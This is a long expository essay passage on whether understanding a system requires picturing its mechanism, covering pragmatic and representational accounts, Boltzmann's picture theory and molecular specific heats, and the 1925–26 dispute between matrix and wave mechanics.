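# Can one understand a system without being able to picture its mechanism? Pragmatic and representational accounts of understanding

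## What does it mean to understand a system, and what counts as picturing it?

To understand something is to have made sense of it, such as why a bridge fell, how an engine runs, or what a theory implies. Physicists, and later philosophers of science, have disagreed for more than a century about what this involves. Some hold that understanding a system means being able to predict it and handle it correctly. Others hold that it means grasping a correct account of how the system works, and some of these add that one must also be able to visualise it. The disagreement became an open quarrel among physicists in the 1920s, when the first version of quantum mechanics offered nothing to visualise. Philosophers returned to the question in the early 2000s and have since had a new case to debate in computer programs that learn from examples.

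Pragmatic and representational accounts disagree about which of two people understands the steam boiler in an old apartment block. Marta has run it for twenty winters. She can hear when the burner is short of air, she knows how long to leave the feed valve open on a cold morning, and she keeps the tenants warm, but her account of what happens inside the casing is mostly wrong. Jonas started today and has never turned a valve. He has studied a correct diagram, so he can trace the water from the feed pump into the boiler, up to the radiators as steam and back down as condensate, and he can explain why the water level sinks when the return pipe clogs.

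The answer that both Marta and Jonas understand the boiler, each in a way, becomes less convincing once something goes wrong. Suppose the gauge glass, the small tube that shows the water level, runs empty while the burner is on. The right response is to shut off the burner and keep the feed valve closed, because cold water on overheated metal flashes into steam and can burst the vessel. Marta does this at once. Jonas sees that water is missing, and the natural inference from his diagram, to let some in, is dangerous. But if the owner installs a boiler of a different make, Marta's ear becomes much less useful, while Jonas needs only a new diagram. A defender of diagrams can reply that Jonas's was incomplete, since it left out what water does on hot metal, and a defender of skill can reply that Marta's was too narrow. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann held that understanding a mechanism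 means handling it correctly, including when it breaks down.

### Systems, phenomena, theories and models

The boiler is the target system, the thing to be understood, as distinct from anything written or drawn about it. A phenomenon is something the system does, such as losing pressure every morning at six. Thermodynamics is a theory that covers boilers, refrigerators and stars. Jonas's diagram is a model, a simplified representation of this one boiler.

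A person can understand any of these and not the others. A student who solves every problem in the thermodynamics textbook may have no idea why the pipes knock. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) treats phenomena as what scientists ultimately want to understand, and theories and models as things they often have to understand in order to do so. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2013) defines understanding why a phenomenon occurs as grasping a correct explanation of it, and understanding a theory as being able to construct, or at least grasp, a range of potential explanations that the theory would supply. Potential explanations need not be correct, so a historian of chemistry can understand the old theory that burning things give off a substance named phlogiston without understanding fire any better.

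The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). When a driver reads the fuel gauge to learn how much fuel is left, the fuel is the object and the gauge is the vehicle. If someone studies the gauge for its own sake, the gauge becomes the object. Similarly, anyone who knows a model very well risks making the model, rather than the system it represents, the object of their understanding without noticing.

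Philosophers also distinguish understanding why one thing happened from understanding a whole subject matter, which they call objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports Stephen Grimm's suggestion that the object of such understanding be thought of as a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. Understanding a boiler is objectual understanding, and it comes in degrees, so Marta and Jonas may each have some.

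### Knowledge, explanation and the feeling of insight

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, and know next to nothing else about rain. Understanding seems to require connecting facts. *Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp 2015) describes a man who learns four facts about a strip of litmus paper that turned red, among them that the sample was acidic and that acids turn blue litmus red. He learns each fact from a different informant, in a different language. He speaks all the languages but has not yet put the four facts together, so he understands little or nothing even though he knows everything he needs.

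Another difference, according to de Regt and colleagues, is that explanation can be a relation between a theory and a phenomenon, while understanding always involves a person as well. For example, thermodynamics explains the morning drop in pressure whether or not anyone understands it.

Whether one can understand something without having an explanation is more contentious. Peter Lipton thought one can, and Kelp retells the best of his cases, which comes from Galileo. Suppose heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and tie a light body to a heavy one. The light one should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy body alone. But the pair is heavier than either body, so it should also fall faster. The supposition leads to a contradiction, and whoever follows the argument sees that the acceleration of a falling body cannot depend on its mass. Lipton held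 that the argument provides understanding without an explanation, because it only rules out this dependence and gives no direct answer to why bodies fall as they do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two examples to show a disagreement over how much of a mechanism one must know to understand why something happened. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know why litmus paper turned red (it went into acid) without understanding why, because they don't know how acid turns the paper red. Grimm replies that he understands perfectly well that his eyes are watering because he is chopping onions, though he could not describe the chemistry. If understanding required knowing the chemistry, most everyday understanding would not count. A middle position grants the person chopping onions some understanding, though perhaps not a lot. This seems right, but it doesn't specify what is missing.

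The feeling of insight, the "aha", is a poor guide to whether someone understands a system. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Henk de Regt, the philosopher who has done most to revive the pragmatic account, holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Lipton and Grimm thought it could help to steer inquiry, and some contributors to the collection that opens with *Understanding in science and beyond* defend a "phenomenal" theory, which ties understanding to conscious experience. Even so, asking people whether they feel they understand a boiler is hardly a test of whether they do.

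### Three senses of "picture"

People who say that one must be able to picture a system to understand it may mean any of three things. The picture may be a visual mental image. It may be a description of parts moving in space and time, whether or not anybody visualises it. Or it may be any internal structure that represents the system, however little the two resemble each other. Boltzmann used the German word *Bild*, "picture", in this last sense. He thought of a scientific theory as a mental picture that has, as de Regt writes in *Ludwig Boltzmann's Bildtheorie and scientific understanding*, "at best a partial similarity to reality".

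Jonas's diagram shows that a description of parts does not need a mental image. It consists of circles, lines and letters and looks nothing like a boiler. He can trace the water's path with a finger and reason correctly about which valve feeds which pipe without visualizing a boiler.

Equations can also leave out a system's parts. Matrix mechanics, the 1925 version of quantum theory, let physicists calculate the light that atoms emit from arrays of numbers, without describing electrons travelling along paths. According to de Regt and colleagues, the physicists around Copenhagen and Göttingen believed in 1926 that they could understand atoms with it, and most others disagreed. Erwin Schrödinger, the most prominent of those others, objected that we cannot understand at all what we cannot comprehend in space and time. Lord Kelvin had set a similar test in the nineteenth century when he asked,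 "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Both men wanted a description of parts in space and time, which matrix mechanics did not give, so it was a picture only in Boltzmann's liberal sense.

Keil's cyclists ride well without a diagram or an equation. Many of them could not correctly describe how the pedals move the bicycle, and any mental image they have of a bicycle does not help them stay upright. Whether something in a rider's nervous system nevertheless represents the bicycle is a separate and partly empirical question, which nobody can settle by asking riders what they picture.

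So the strength of the demand for a picture depends on what "picture" means. Few philosophers now think understanding requires a visual image. Many, including several who stress ability, think it requires some internal structure that represents the system. The demand for parts in space and time falls between these two, and it caused most of the difficulty in physics.

### Two accounts, and the mixtures

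On the pragmatic account, a person understands a system to the extent that they can infer, predict and act correctly with regard to it. On the representational account, they understand it to the extent that they grasp a correct explanation of how or why it behaves as it does.

Kelp calls the main modern forms of these views "manipulationist" and "explanationist". The first label can mislead, because Kelp's manipulationists primarily manipulate a representation of the thing, and only sometimes the thing itself. De Regt (2015) holds that understanding a phenomenon is the skill of using a theory to predict the target system's behaviour. Crucially, the theory must be intelligible to its users, but it need not be true. Marta has no theory, so on de Regt's account, which is about science, she does not understand the boiler scientifically, despite her skill. Kelp objects that requiring a theory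 makes understanding too highbrow. Explanationists usually require that one know a correct explanation. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, keeps the demand for correctness but drops the explanation, holding that one understands a phenomenon when one grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what.

Kelp uses two imaginary characters to argue against the manipulationist. The first invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants at the bottom of the ocean. She can vary the story, correct small errors in it and draw conclusions from it, and by sheer luck it is true. Kelp holds that she has gained no understanding of elephants. Because the story is true, the manipulationist cannot make the obvious reply that it would fail as soon as she relied on it. The second character is an omniscient being who knows every fact, including which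 facts follow from which, but cannot draw an inference or make a prediction. Kelp thinks it plausible that this being understands everything. This case is less persuasive, because a being that cannot reason from one thought to the next is so unlike us that a pragmatist may reject Kelp's intuition, and many readers will have no intuition about it.

Few accounts are purely pragmatic or purely representational. Daniel Wilkenfeld, whom Kelp classes as a manipulationist, requires a mental representation that one could modify in small ways to make useful inferences about the object or to manipulate it. De Regt's criterion for understanding a phenomenon includes an explanation of it, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. Conversely, Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, requires a correct explanation but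 analyses grasping it as an ability, roughly the ability to recognise instances of the properties the explanation mentions. Kelp, who belongs to neither camp, holds that maximal understanding of a thing is complete and well-connected knowledge of it, and that it is true to say outright that someone understands it if they know enough for the task that the context sets. On this view, the answer to the boiler question depends on whether the building needs someone to get it through a cold night or someone to redesign the pipes.

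The two sides still disagree about whether a correct account of a system or the abilities it gives people are more fundamental to understanding. Pragmatists value a correct account only to the extent that it enables people to do things. Representationalists, including the philosophers who look for mechanisms, treat these abilities as good evidence that someone has grasped how the system works, but hold that people can have the abilities without that grasp.

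### Why philosophers left the question alone

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science wrote a great deal about explanation and very little about understanding, mainly because of Carl Hempel. He was a logical empiricist, part of a movement that analysed science by its logic and evidence and left the psychology of scientists to psychologists. On his model, an explanation is an argument showing that an event follows, with certainty or high probability, from general laws and particular circumstances. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel wrote that words like "comprehensible" concern "the psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation" and have no place in the vocabulary of logic. He compared an explanation to a mathematical proof, which is still a proof even if it baffles a beginner.

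Hempel illustrates the pragmatic side of explanation with a man who noticed that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut the heating off. This explanation might satisfy the man whether or not he knew how a thermostat works, and Hempel concluded that satisfying a questioner is different from being logically complete. That is surely correct, but the man's grasp of the matter may still be of interest to philosophy.

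Hempel was less hostile to understanding than he is usually made out to be. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) collects passages in which he calls understanding the goal of scientific explanation, meaning by it the insight that an event fits a pattern of laws. This raises the problem of how the goal can depend on persons when the quality of an explanation does not. Hu's solution is that a good explanation is one that would give understanding to ideal scientists, who can follow every step, though Hu concedes that Hempel never made this argument. Even on this reading, the skills of actual people, which are the subject of the pragmatic account, do not affect how good an explanation is.

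Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that teachers test understanding in examinations all the time, so it can hardly be a private feeling. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that a philosophical theory of explanation should tell us what sort of understanding scientific explanations give, and how they give it. Understanding can have a psychological element without ruling out such a theory, since knowledge involves belief, which is psychological, and few people think that knowledge is merely subjective. The subject grew quickly only after 2004, when de Regt separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. De Regt (2009), in *The epistemic value of understanding*, then argued against Hempel that science cannot reach its epistemic aims without the pragmatic aspects that Hempel had set aside.

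### A system that comes without a diagram

Jonas has a diagram because engineers designed the boiler part by part. No such diagram exists at the start for a neural network, a computer program that turns input numbers, which may encode a photograph or a sentence, into output numbers. It does this through many simple units. Each unit typically multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Programmers choose the arrangement of the units but do not write the weights. A training procedure usually starts the weights at random, then adjusts them in small steps over many examples until the outputs score well on some chosen measure. A large network has billions of weights, and an engineer who has the file can read them all and still not know how the network tells a dog from a cat.

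## What did Boltzmann mean by saying that to understand a mechanism is to handle it correctly?

Nineteenth-century physicists also studied systems for which they had no diagram. They could not open up a gas to see what its molecules were doing, or take apart the aether, the invisible medium that most of them believed carried light. Instead, they usually invented a mechanism that would behave in the same way. Lord Kelvin's test of understanding was whether we can make such a mechanical model. He proposed it in lectures in Baltimore in 1884, and many physicists of the time agreed, according to de Regt in *Kelvin's dictum revived*. In Lecture 20, quoted in Today in Science History's *Make a mechanical model*, Kelvin put it more personally: "I can never satisfy myself until I can make a mechanical model".

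Boltzmann also liked models. In *Theoretical Physics and Philosophical Problems*, a selection of his essays in English, Boltzmann (1974) recalls that as a shortsighted student he could not see the blackboard and had to imagine everything, and he praises the cardboard and plaster models that had since come into use. But he knew that Kelvin's test was flawed because one could often make too many models. James Clerk Maxwell first reached his equations for electricity and magnetism by imagining a medium full of elaborate moving parts. He then showed that many other mechanisms would lead to the same equations, and said explicitly that he did not believe nature contained any such machinery.

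Suppose two engineers each build a sealed box of gears that behaves, from the outside, exactly like a certain electromagnet. Both engineers pass Kelvin's test, although the boxes work differently inside and neither resembles the magnet. It isn't obvious what either engineer has understood.

### Hertz's pictures, and what Boltzmann made of them

The physicist Heinrich Hertz gave a general account of what such models do in *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894). He wrote that we make images of external objects so that "the necessary consequents of the images in thought" are images of what necessarily follows in nature. For example, an astronomer represents Jupiter by a point with a mass, a position and a velocity, and calculates where the point will be in a month. If the image is good, the calculated position represents where Jupiter will be. In a passage that Hüttemann quotes in *Pluralism and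 the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science*, Hertz adds that images need not agree with things in any other respect, and that we cannot know whether they do.

Since several images can meet this demand, Hertz set three requirements for choosing among them. An image must be permissible, meaning it must not contradict the laws of thought. It must be correct, meaning its consequences must not conflict with experience. It should also be appropriate. Of two permissible and correct images, the more appropriate one captures more of the object's essential relations and contains fewer superfluous ones. We can determine by logic whether an image is permissible, and by the experiments done so far whether it is correct. We judge how appropriate it is by comparing it with other images, and a better one may always turn up.

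Hertz's image of mechanics did without forces. Other physicists had one body pull on another, but he assumed that hidden masses were connected to the visible ones and made the visible ones move as they do. *Mechanics without Mechanisms* recounts that Hermann von Helmholtz, in his introduction to Hertz's book, complained that Hertz had given no examples of how this was supposed to work. Boltzmann tried to supply one but could not find suitable hidden masses even for quite a simple case, and in 1898 he put the problem to a congress of German scientists. He admired the simplicity of Hertz's system, but physicists could not yet do anything with it, and he thought it would remain of "purely academic interest" until somebody solved the problem.

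In Munich in 1899, Boltzmann drew a conclusion from Hertz that went further than the three requirements. He argued that a theory never coincides with nature but is related to phenomena as a sign is to the thing it designates. Physicists should therefore look for the simplest picture that represents the phenomena as accurately as possible, rather than for an absolutely correct theory. Two quite different theories might turn out equally simple and accurate, and then both would be equally correct. In his view, someone who insists that only one theory is correct is merely expressing a conviction that nobody could find another as good. For Boltzmann, the old question of whether matter consists of atoms or is continuous then becomes the question of which of the two gives the better picture.

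Hüttemann argues that Hertz would not have agreed. Hertz allowed several images of the same objects, but only until all the evidence was in. His own experiments had decided between Maxwell's theory and its rivals, and he expected the same to happen in mechanics. He also wanted to separate what in a theory is due to nature from what we add. In lectures at Kiel in 1884, he used the diameter of an atom as an example. Perhaps we may not speak literally of such a diameter, but the number still connects a gas's conduction of heat with its internal friction and the way it bends light, and those connections are real. Hüttemann concedes that Hertz's theory may imply what Boltzmann took from it. This seems fair, because if matching consequences are all we can ever check, it is hard to see what would guarantee that only one image survives.

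Boltzmann's colleague Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist, advised against forming any pictures, and others held that physicists should simply write down equations that fit the measurements. Boltzmann replied that equations are pictures too. He took the equation for the flow of heat through a body and spelled out the instructions it abbreviates. One imagines the body as many small elements, each with a temperature, and after a short time gives each element the average temperature of its neighbours. In a long row of elements at 0 degrees with a single one at 100, the hot element falls to 0 after one step and its two neighbours rise to 50. After two steps the middle element is at 50, and the elements two places away on either side are at 25. One then repeats the calculation with ever smaller elements and shorter steps until the result no longer changes noticeably. Boltzmann argued that anyone who uses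 the equation has already imagined a large number of separate things and has only forgotten doing so.

This is the widest of the three senses of "picture". In this sense, nobody can do physics without a picture, so having one cannot distinguish people who understand a system from people who don't.

### The Vienna lecture of 1902

In October 1902, Boltzmann returned to his old chair in Vienna and gave an inaugural lecture on mechanics. He described a reversal in physics. Physicists had long tried to explain electricity and magnetism by the motions of small particles, but now some of them wanted to explain motion itself, including the inertia of bodies, by electrical processes in the aether. The aether, "quite obscure in itself", would then be the mechanism that explained all other mechanisms. Boltzmann then asked what it means to have a perfectly correct understanding of a mechanism.

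Boltzmann answered that everybody knows the practical criterion for understanding a mechanism is being able to handle it correctly. Few people would dispute that, since a criterion may be only a convenient sign of understanding. But he went further and called this ability "the only tenable definition of understanding a mechanism".

Boltzmann raised and rejected the objection that someone can learn how to handle a mechanism without understanding it, saying that it "will not hold water". He thought we say such a person does not understand merely because their knowledge covers only the mechanism's regular operation. They no longer know what to do when something breaks, malfunctions or is disturbed in some other unforeseen way. When somebody knows the right thing to do in these cases as well, we say that they understand. The person in the objection therefore cannot handle the mechanism correctly,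 and so is not a counterexample to Boltzmann's definition. The disturbance condition is the requirement that a person who understands a mechanism also knows what to do when things go wrong.

Boltzmann ended by saying that how we are to form concepts "cannot be defined and is indeed quite indifferent", provided that they always lead to the correct mode of action.

Boltzmann immediately applied the same standard to solipsism, the view that the world is only a product of one's own mind. He confessed that solipsism had once tempted him, and that it had led him to act wrongly and come to harm. This delighted him because it gave him the only kind of proof of an external world that he thought possible, namely that people who doubt its existence are less able to act appropriately. In a 1905 lecture he gave philosophy the task of forming its basic concepts so that they provide the most precise instructions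 for intervening in the world. His definition of understanding was thus one application of a general policy, and a reader who rejects the policy has less reason to accept the definition.

### Does the reply bring the inside back in?

Suppose Marta goes on holiday and leaves her nephew a card with six instructions for the boiler. He keeps the tenants warm for a week. Then the gauge glass runs empty, which the card doesn't cover, and he has no idea what to do. Boltzmann's account fits this case well, since it would be odd to insist that the nephew also lacks some further thing called understanding.

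But Marta could add lines to the card about the gauge glass and the return pipe. If the boiler has twenty parts, and each can work properly, stick open or stick shut, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states. A card with the right response to each would satisfy the disturbance condition, at least for breakdowns of this kind. A nephew who had memorised it would understand the boiler by Boltzmann's definition, even if he had no idea why any of the responses was right. Many people will find this hard to accept.

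No actual nephew could memorise 3.5 billion lines. Anyone who copes with a wide range of breakdowns has to work out most of the responses when they are needed, and to do that they must know something about how the parts affect one another. This knowledge of the inside makes correct handling possible, and defenders of the representational account will say that it is the understanding.

In his remark about concepts, Boltzmann already assumed that people who handle a mechanism form some conception of it. He denied only that it matters which conception they form, as long as they act correctly. The two sides therefore disagree only about whether someone who has the wrong picture, but would do the right thing in every circumstance, lacks anything.

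Almost nobody could handle a boiler correctly with the wrong idea of what is inside it. Handling a boiler includes taking off the casing and replacing a valve, and someone with the wrong idea will sooner or later reach for a part that isn't there. For machines that people can open, then, the disturbance condition is almost as strict as requiring a correct diagram. But someone can correctly handle a system that nobody can open, such as the aether or, in 1902, a molecule, and still have the wrong account of it. Boltzmann had been talking about these systems just before he gave his definition.

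There is also a gap in his argument. He observed when people say that someone understands, and concluded that understanding consists in meeting those conditions. A doctor may say that a child has measles whenever a certain rash appears, and be right every time, but measles is an infection and the rash is a sign of it. Likewise, the ability to deal with disturbances could be an excellent sign of understanding without being the same thing. Boltzmann's general policy would lead him to ask what practical difference the distinction makes. With measles, a doctor who knows about the infection can isolate the child before the rash appears. It is less clear whether the distinction makes a practical difference for understanding, and he does not settle the question in his lecture.

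Boltzmann required only that a person know the right thing to do, not that they be able to do it. A retired engineer who can no longer turn a valve, but can tell someone else which one to turn, understands the boiler. Boltzmann was also defining *perfectly* correct understanding, so the fact that nobody knows what to do in all possible cases doesn't count against his definition.

### A false picture of a gas

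A physicist can predict how a gas will respond when someone heats it, compresses it, or sends a sound through it, but can't handle its molecules the way one handles a valve. The example Boltzmann argued over longest was how much heat it takes to warm a gas.

A gas in a sealed, rigid container needs less heat to warm by one degree than the same gas when it is free to expand, because an expanding gas also uses energy to push back its surroundings. The ratio of the two amounts depends on how many independent ways a molecule can take up energy, which physicists call its degrees of freedom. According to the theory that Maxwell and Boltzmann developed, each degree of freedom receives the same share on average. If a molecule has *f* degrees of freedom, warming one mole of gas (a standard number of molecules) by one degree at fixed volume takes *f*/2 × *R*, where *R* is about 8.3 joules. At fixed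 pressure, the expansion takes one more *R*. The ratio is therefore (*f*/2 + 1) / (*f*/2), or 1 + 2/*f*.

Each picture of a molecule gives a number that an experiment can check:

| Picture of the molecule | *f* | Joules per mole per degree, fixed volume | Same, fixed pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ball | 3 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 1.67 |
| Smooth rigid dumbbell | 5 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 1.40 |
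| Rigid body without an axis of symmetry | 6 | 24.9 | 33.3 | 1.33 |
| Dumbbell whose two ends also vibrate | 7 | 29.1 | 37.4 | 1.29 |

Rudolf Clausius had calculated that the ratio of specific heats would be 1.67 if gas molecules were balls. No gas then known had that ratio, and he concluded that no gas was that simple. Maxwell calculated 1.33 for molecules that are not spherical. As Boltzmann told the story in Munich, Maxwell then rejected his own theory because the best-known gases, such as oxygen and nitrogen, have a ratio of 1.4. He had overlooked molecules that are symmetrical about one axis, like a dumbbell. A dumbbell can move in three directions and tumble in two ways. It can also spin about its long axis, but if its surface is smooth, collisions cannot change the speed of that spin, so the spin takes no share of the heat. That leaves five degrees of freedom and a ratio of exactly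 1.4.

August Kundt and Emil Warburg also measured the value for balls, 1.67, in mercury vapour, but the experiment was difficult and other physicists almost forgot it. Then argon and the other gases that Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered in the 1890s gave the same value. Boltzmann wondered how the theory would have fared if Clausius had known of these gases from the start.

However, physicists already had good reason to think that molecules are not rigid. Glowing gases give off light of many sharply defined colours, and the natural explanation was that something inside the molecule vibrates. A single vibration between the two ends of the dumbbell adds two degrees of freedom, one for the motion and one for the stretching of the bond, and lowers the ratio to 1.29. At that ratio, the speed of sound in air at 20 degrees would be about 329 metres per second instead of 343. Enough vibrations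 to account for all the colours would bring the ratio close to 1.

Boltzmann answered his British critics in the journal *Nature* in 1895. He granted that molecules probably consist of smaller atoms, but argued that they can still behave as rigid bodies when they collide. Their internal vibrations might exchange energy with the rest of their motion so slowly that a cooled gas would keep its old vibrations for days or even years, and nobody measuring heat would notice the exchange. The colours might come from the surrounding aether, which would vibrate at a frequency set by the shape of the hollow that the molecule made in it. He admitted that this was improbable, but he needed it only to be possible, because then the problem had a solution, and "nature will have found a better solution than mine".

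Boltzmann was right that the vibrations of molecules take almost no share of the heat, but he was wrong about the reason. There is no aether, and most of the visible colours come from electrons changing their state. Quantum theory later showed that a molecule can take up vibrational energy only in steps of a fixed size. At room temperature, one step is about eight times the typical thermal energy for oxygen and about eleven times for nitrogen, so hardly any molecules in a room are vibrating.

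His rigid dumbbell was thus a false picture, and he more or less knew it. But it gave the right ratio of specific heats for the most common gases, which kept alive a theory that Maxwell had been ready to drop. It also let physicists infer a molecule's shape from measurements of heat, so that a ratio of 1.67 became evidence that argon consists of single atoms. And it showed that the theory's problem had to do with vibrations, since movement and tumbling together accounted for all the measured heat. De Regt (2006), in *Modelling Molecules*, draws on the model-building of this period to argue against Hempel, and the dumbbell is a good example for his argument. Boltzmann had to judge which of a molecule's properties he could leave out, because no law of physics required him to treat it as rigid when he had reason to believe it was not.

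The disturbance condition also applies to the picture itself. At about 1,700 degrees Celsius, nitrogen molecules vibrate and the ratio falls to about 1.3. An engineer who believes the molecules are rigid dumbbells will miscalculate because they are not rigid. Representationalists can take this as support, since a more correct account would have given the right ratio. But Boltzmann said in Munich that molecules do not behave like elastic bodies at very high temperatures. A physicist who uses the dumbbell with that warning in mind handles the gas correctly up to the point where the picture fails, and knows roughly where that point is. This physicist can do more than calculate 1.4, but still lacks a correct account of the molecule.

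Boltzmann did not think that such successes prove a picture true. He gave the example of Wilhelm Weber's theory of electricity, according to which a moving charge acts differently from one at rest. The American physicist Henry Rowland confirmed this by experiment just when other evidence had shown the theory to be inadequate, and Maxwell's theory turned out to have the same consequence. Boltzmann concluded that even an incorrect theory can be useful if it leads to new experiments.

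### Did Boltzmann believe in his pictures?

How far Boltzmann supports the pragmatic account depends on what he thought his pictures were. De Regt reads him as a forerunner of the account, and argues that commentators had discussed the picture theory only as part of the debate over whether theories describe reality, ignoring what it implies about understanding, which Boltzmann regarded as a central goal of science. On this reading, Boltzmann accepted in the 1890s that mechanical models could no longer be considered realistic descriptions, but kept them because they still helped physicists understand the phenomena. De Regt takes the same view today, and holds that Kelvin's demand for mechanical models can survive in this weaker form.

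Others find more realism in Boltzmann. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science points to the last words of an 1897 paper, "do move!", which echo what Galileo is supposed to have muttered about the earth after his trial. *When realism made a difference* describes how Boltzmann tried to prove that conceptions of nature without atoms are inconsistent, which would be a strange project if he regarded atoms as just one convenient picture among several. In the *Nature* article, Boltzmann wrote that we can hardly doubt that in gases "certain entities", whose number and size we can roughly determine, "fly about pell-mell". The historian Martin Klein holds that Boltzmann never asserted that gases really consist of atoms, while the biographer Engelbert Broda considers him a realist or materialist. The physicist S. R. de Groot, in his foreword to the English essays, sides with Klein but adds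 that the two may be closer than their labels suggest.

Ribeiro and Videira take a middle position in *Theory assessment and reality in Boltzmann's epistemological thinking*. They argue that Boltzmann was a moderate realist, who never doubted that there is a world for theories to represent but did not think that any theory could represent it completely or be the only one to represent it. This reading fits most of his texts. Boltzmann asked physicists to leave the widest possible room for ideas about the nature of molecules, which they could do while being confident that a gas consists of small moving things. The reading fits less well with the lectures he gave near the end of his life. After the physicist Ernst Mach declared in a debate that he did not believe atoms exist, Boltzmann came to wonder what it meant to ask whether they do. He said in 1903 that we know what we are asking when we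 ask whether unicorns exist, because we can compare them with animals we have seen, but that we have no such comparison for atoms. In 1904 he wrote that we call mental pictures true "only because they are useful in predicting future phenomena" and so in guiding what we do.

If truth is usefulness of this kind, then a correct account of a mechanism is one that leads to correct action, and the dispute between the two accounts of understanding can hardly arise. Few present-day representationalists would accept this view of truth, and de Regt does not need it, because he does not require a theory to be true.

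Boltzmann may also have meant more than one thing by *Bild*. In *Bild-ing Science*, Gimbel (2023) rejects the translation "model" as anachronistic and argues that Boltzmann's pictures play many different roles in proposing, pursuing and justifying scientific beliefs. Boltzmann's essays support this reading. In 1890 the picture is a person's whole inner representation of the world, in 1897 it can be a differential equation, and in 1903 it is the memory of a table or a dog. Boltzmann would readily have given up the rigid dumbbell for a better picture. He would have been less willing to give up his belief in tables, and in an external world generally, although he defended that belief too by pointing to what happens to people who act without it.

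## What did Heisenberg put in place of the visual picture?

Boltzmann's dumbbell model was false, but it had parts that moved through space. In the summer of 1925 Werner Heisenberg, a 23-year-old physicist at Göttingen, gave up picturing even that for the electrons in an atom. Niels Bohr had described them as circling the nucleus on certain permitted orbits, which gave the right colours of light for hydrogen but failed for more complicated atoms. According to the Heisenberg-Gesellschaft, a German society devoted to his work, Heisenberg finished the decisive calculation on the island of Helgoland while recovering from hay fever. His stated guiding principle was that a theory of atoms should contain only observable quantities.

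Physicists had never observed an electron's orbit, but they had measured the light that atoms emit. Each colour of that light comes from a jump between two of the atom's energy levels. In hydrogen the levels lie at −13.6/*n*² electronvolts (eV), for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A jump from the third level to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 1.89 eV, as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres (nm). By the older physics, an electron circling a nucleus should emit light at the frequency of its revolution and at whole multiples of it, but atoms don't do this. So Heisenberg replaced the electron's position with a table that has an entry for every pair of levels. Max Born recognised that these tables follow the rules for matrices, and he, Jordan and Heisenberg developed the scheme into matrix mechanics. By October 1925 Wolfgang Pauli had used it to calculate hydrogen's energy levels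 without using an orbit.

Oddly, the order in which the tables were multiplied mattered. Three times five equals five times three, but with the matrices *q* for position and *p* for momentum (mass times velocity), *pq* − *qp* equals −*iħ*, where *i* is the square root of −1 and *ħ* is Planck's constant *h* divided by 2π. Physicists could calculate with this rule but could not explain what it meant for an electron.

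### Schrödinger's waves

In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger began to publish a rival theory, wave mechanics. He treated the electron as an oscillating cloud of charge that changes smoothly in space and time, and the energy levels as its possible vibrations, like the notes of a violin string. He argued that the two theories were equivalent, and physicists at the time accepted this result although his argument was incomplete. Hilgevoord and Uffink (2016), in *Notes to The Uncertainty Principle*, credit John von Neumann with the first satisfactory proof, in 1932.

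Physicists therefore had two theories that made the same predictions, and for a while in 1926 most of them seemed to prefer Schrödinger's. That preference would make no sense if understanding were only a matter of having the right predictions. A pragmatist can reply that the theories were not equally easy to use. Even Bohr, Heisenberg and Pauli had trouble explaining phenomena with matrices, according to de Regt, whereas every physicist had learned wave equations as a student. So we can't tell from this episode how much of the preference was for a picture and how much was for familiar mathematics.

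Schrödinger wanted the picture, and he gave a reason in a letter to the physicist Wilhelm Wien in August 1926. He wrote that atomic research aims to fit what we learn about atoms into the rest of our thinking. Because our thinking about the external world takes place in space and time, he argued, a theory of atoms that doesn't fit into space and time fails in its whole aim. Albert Einstein was sympathetic. In a letter of the same month in the Einstein Papers, he admired Heisenberg's theory but said of it and Paul Dirac's related work that "to me they don't smell of reality".

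Schrödinger claimed that his theory was *anschaulich* and that matrix mechanics was not. The word literally means "visualisable", but Germans also use it for whatever is easy to grasp. On 8 June 1926 Heisenberg wrote to Pauli that the more he thought about the physical part of Schrödinger's theory, "the more disgusting I find it", and that what Schrödinger wrote about its *Anschaulichkeit* was *Mist*, which has been translated as everything from "poppycock" to "bullshit", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001).

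Schrödinger's picture had serious problems of its own. The wave for a single electron lies in ordinary space, but the wave for the two electrons of a helium atom needs six dimensions, three for each electron, and nobody can visualise that. Einstein wished that someone could move the waves back into three or four dimensions. Schrödinger hoped that a compact bundle of waves would travel like a particle, but Heisenberg pointed out that such a bundle spreads out, except in one special case. For a free electron, his formula implies that a bundle 0.1 nm wide, about the size of an atom, doubles in width within 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. The spreading is too slow to notice in a one-milligram grain of sand, whose bundle would take about 500 million years to double if the grain were located to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

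Heisenberg had criticized Schrödinger's picture without supplying another. In an article later in 1926, he admitted that matrix mechanics lacked what made wave mechanics so attractive, and that physicists were still missing "some essential feature in our image of the structure of matter".

### The two conditions of 1927

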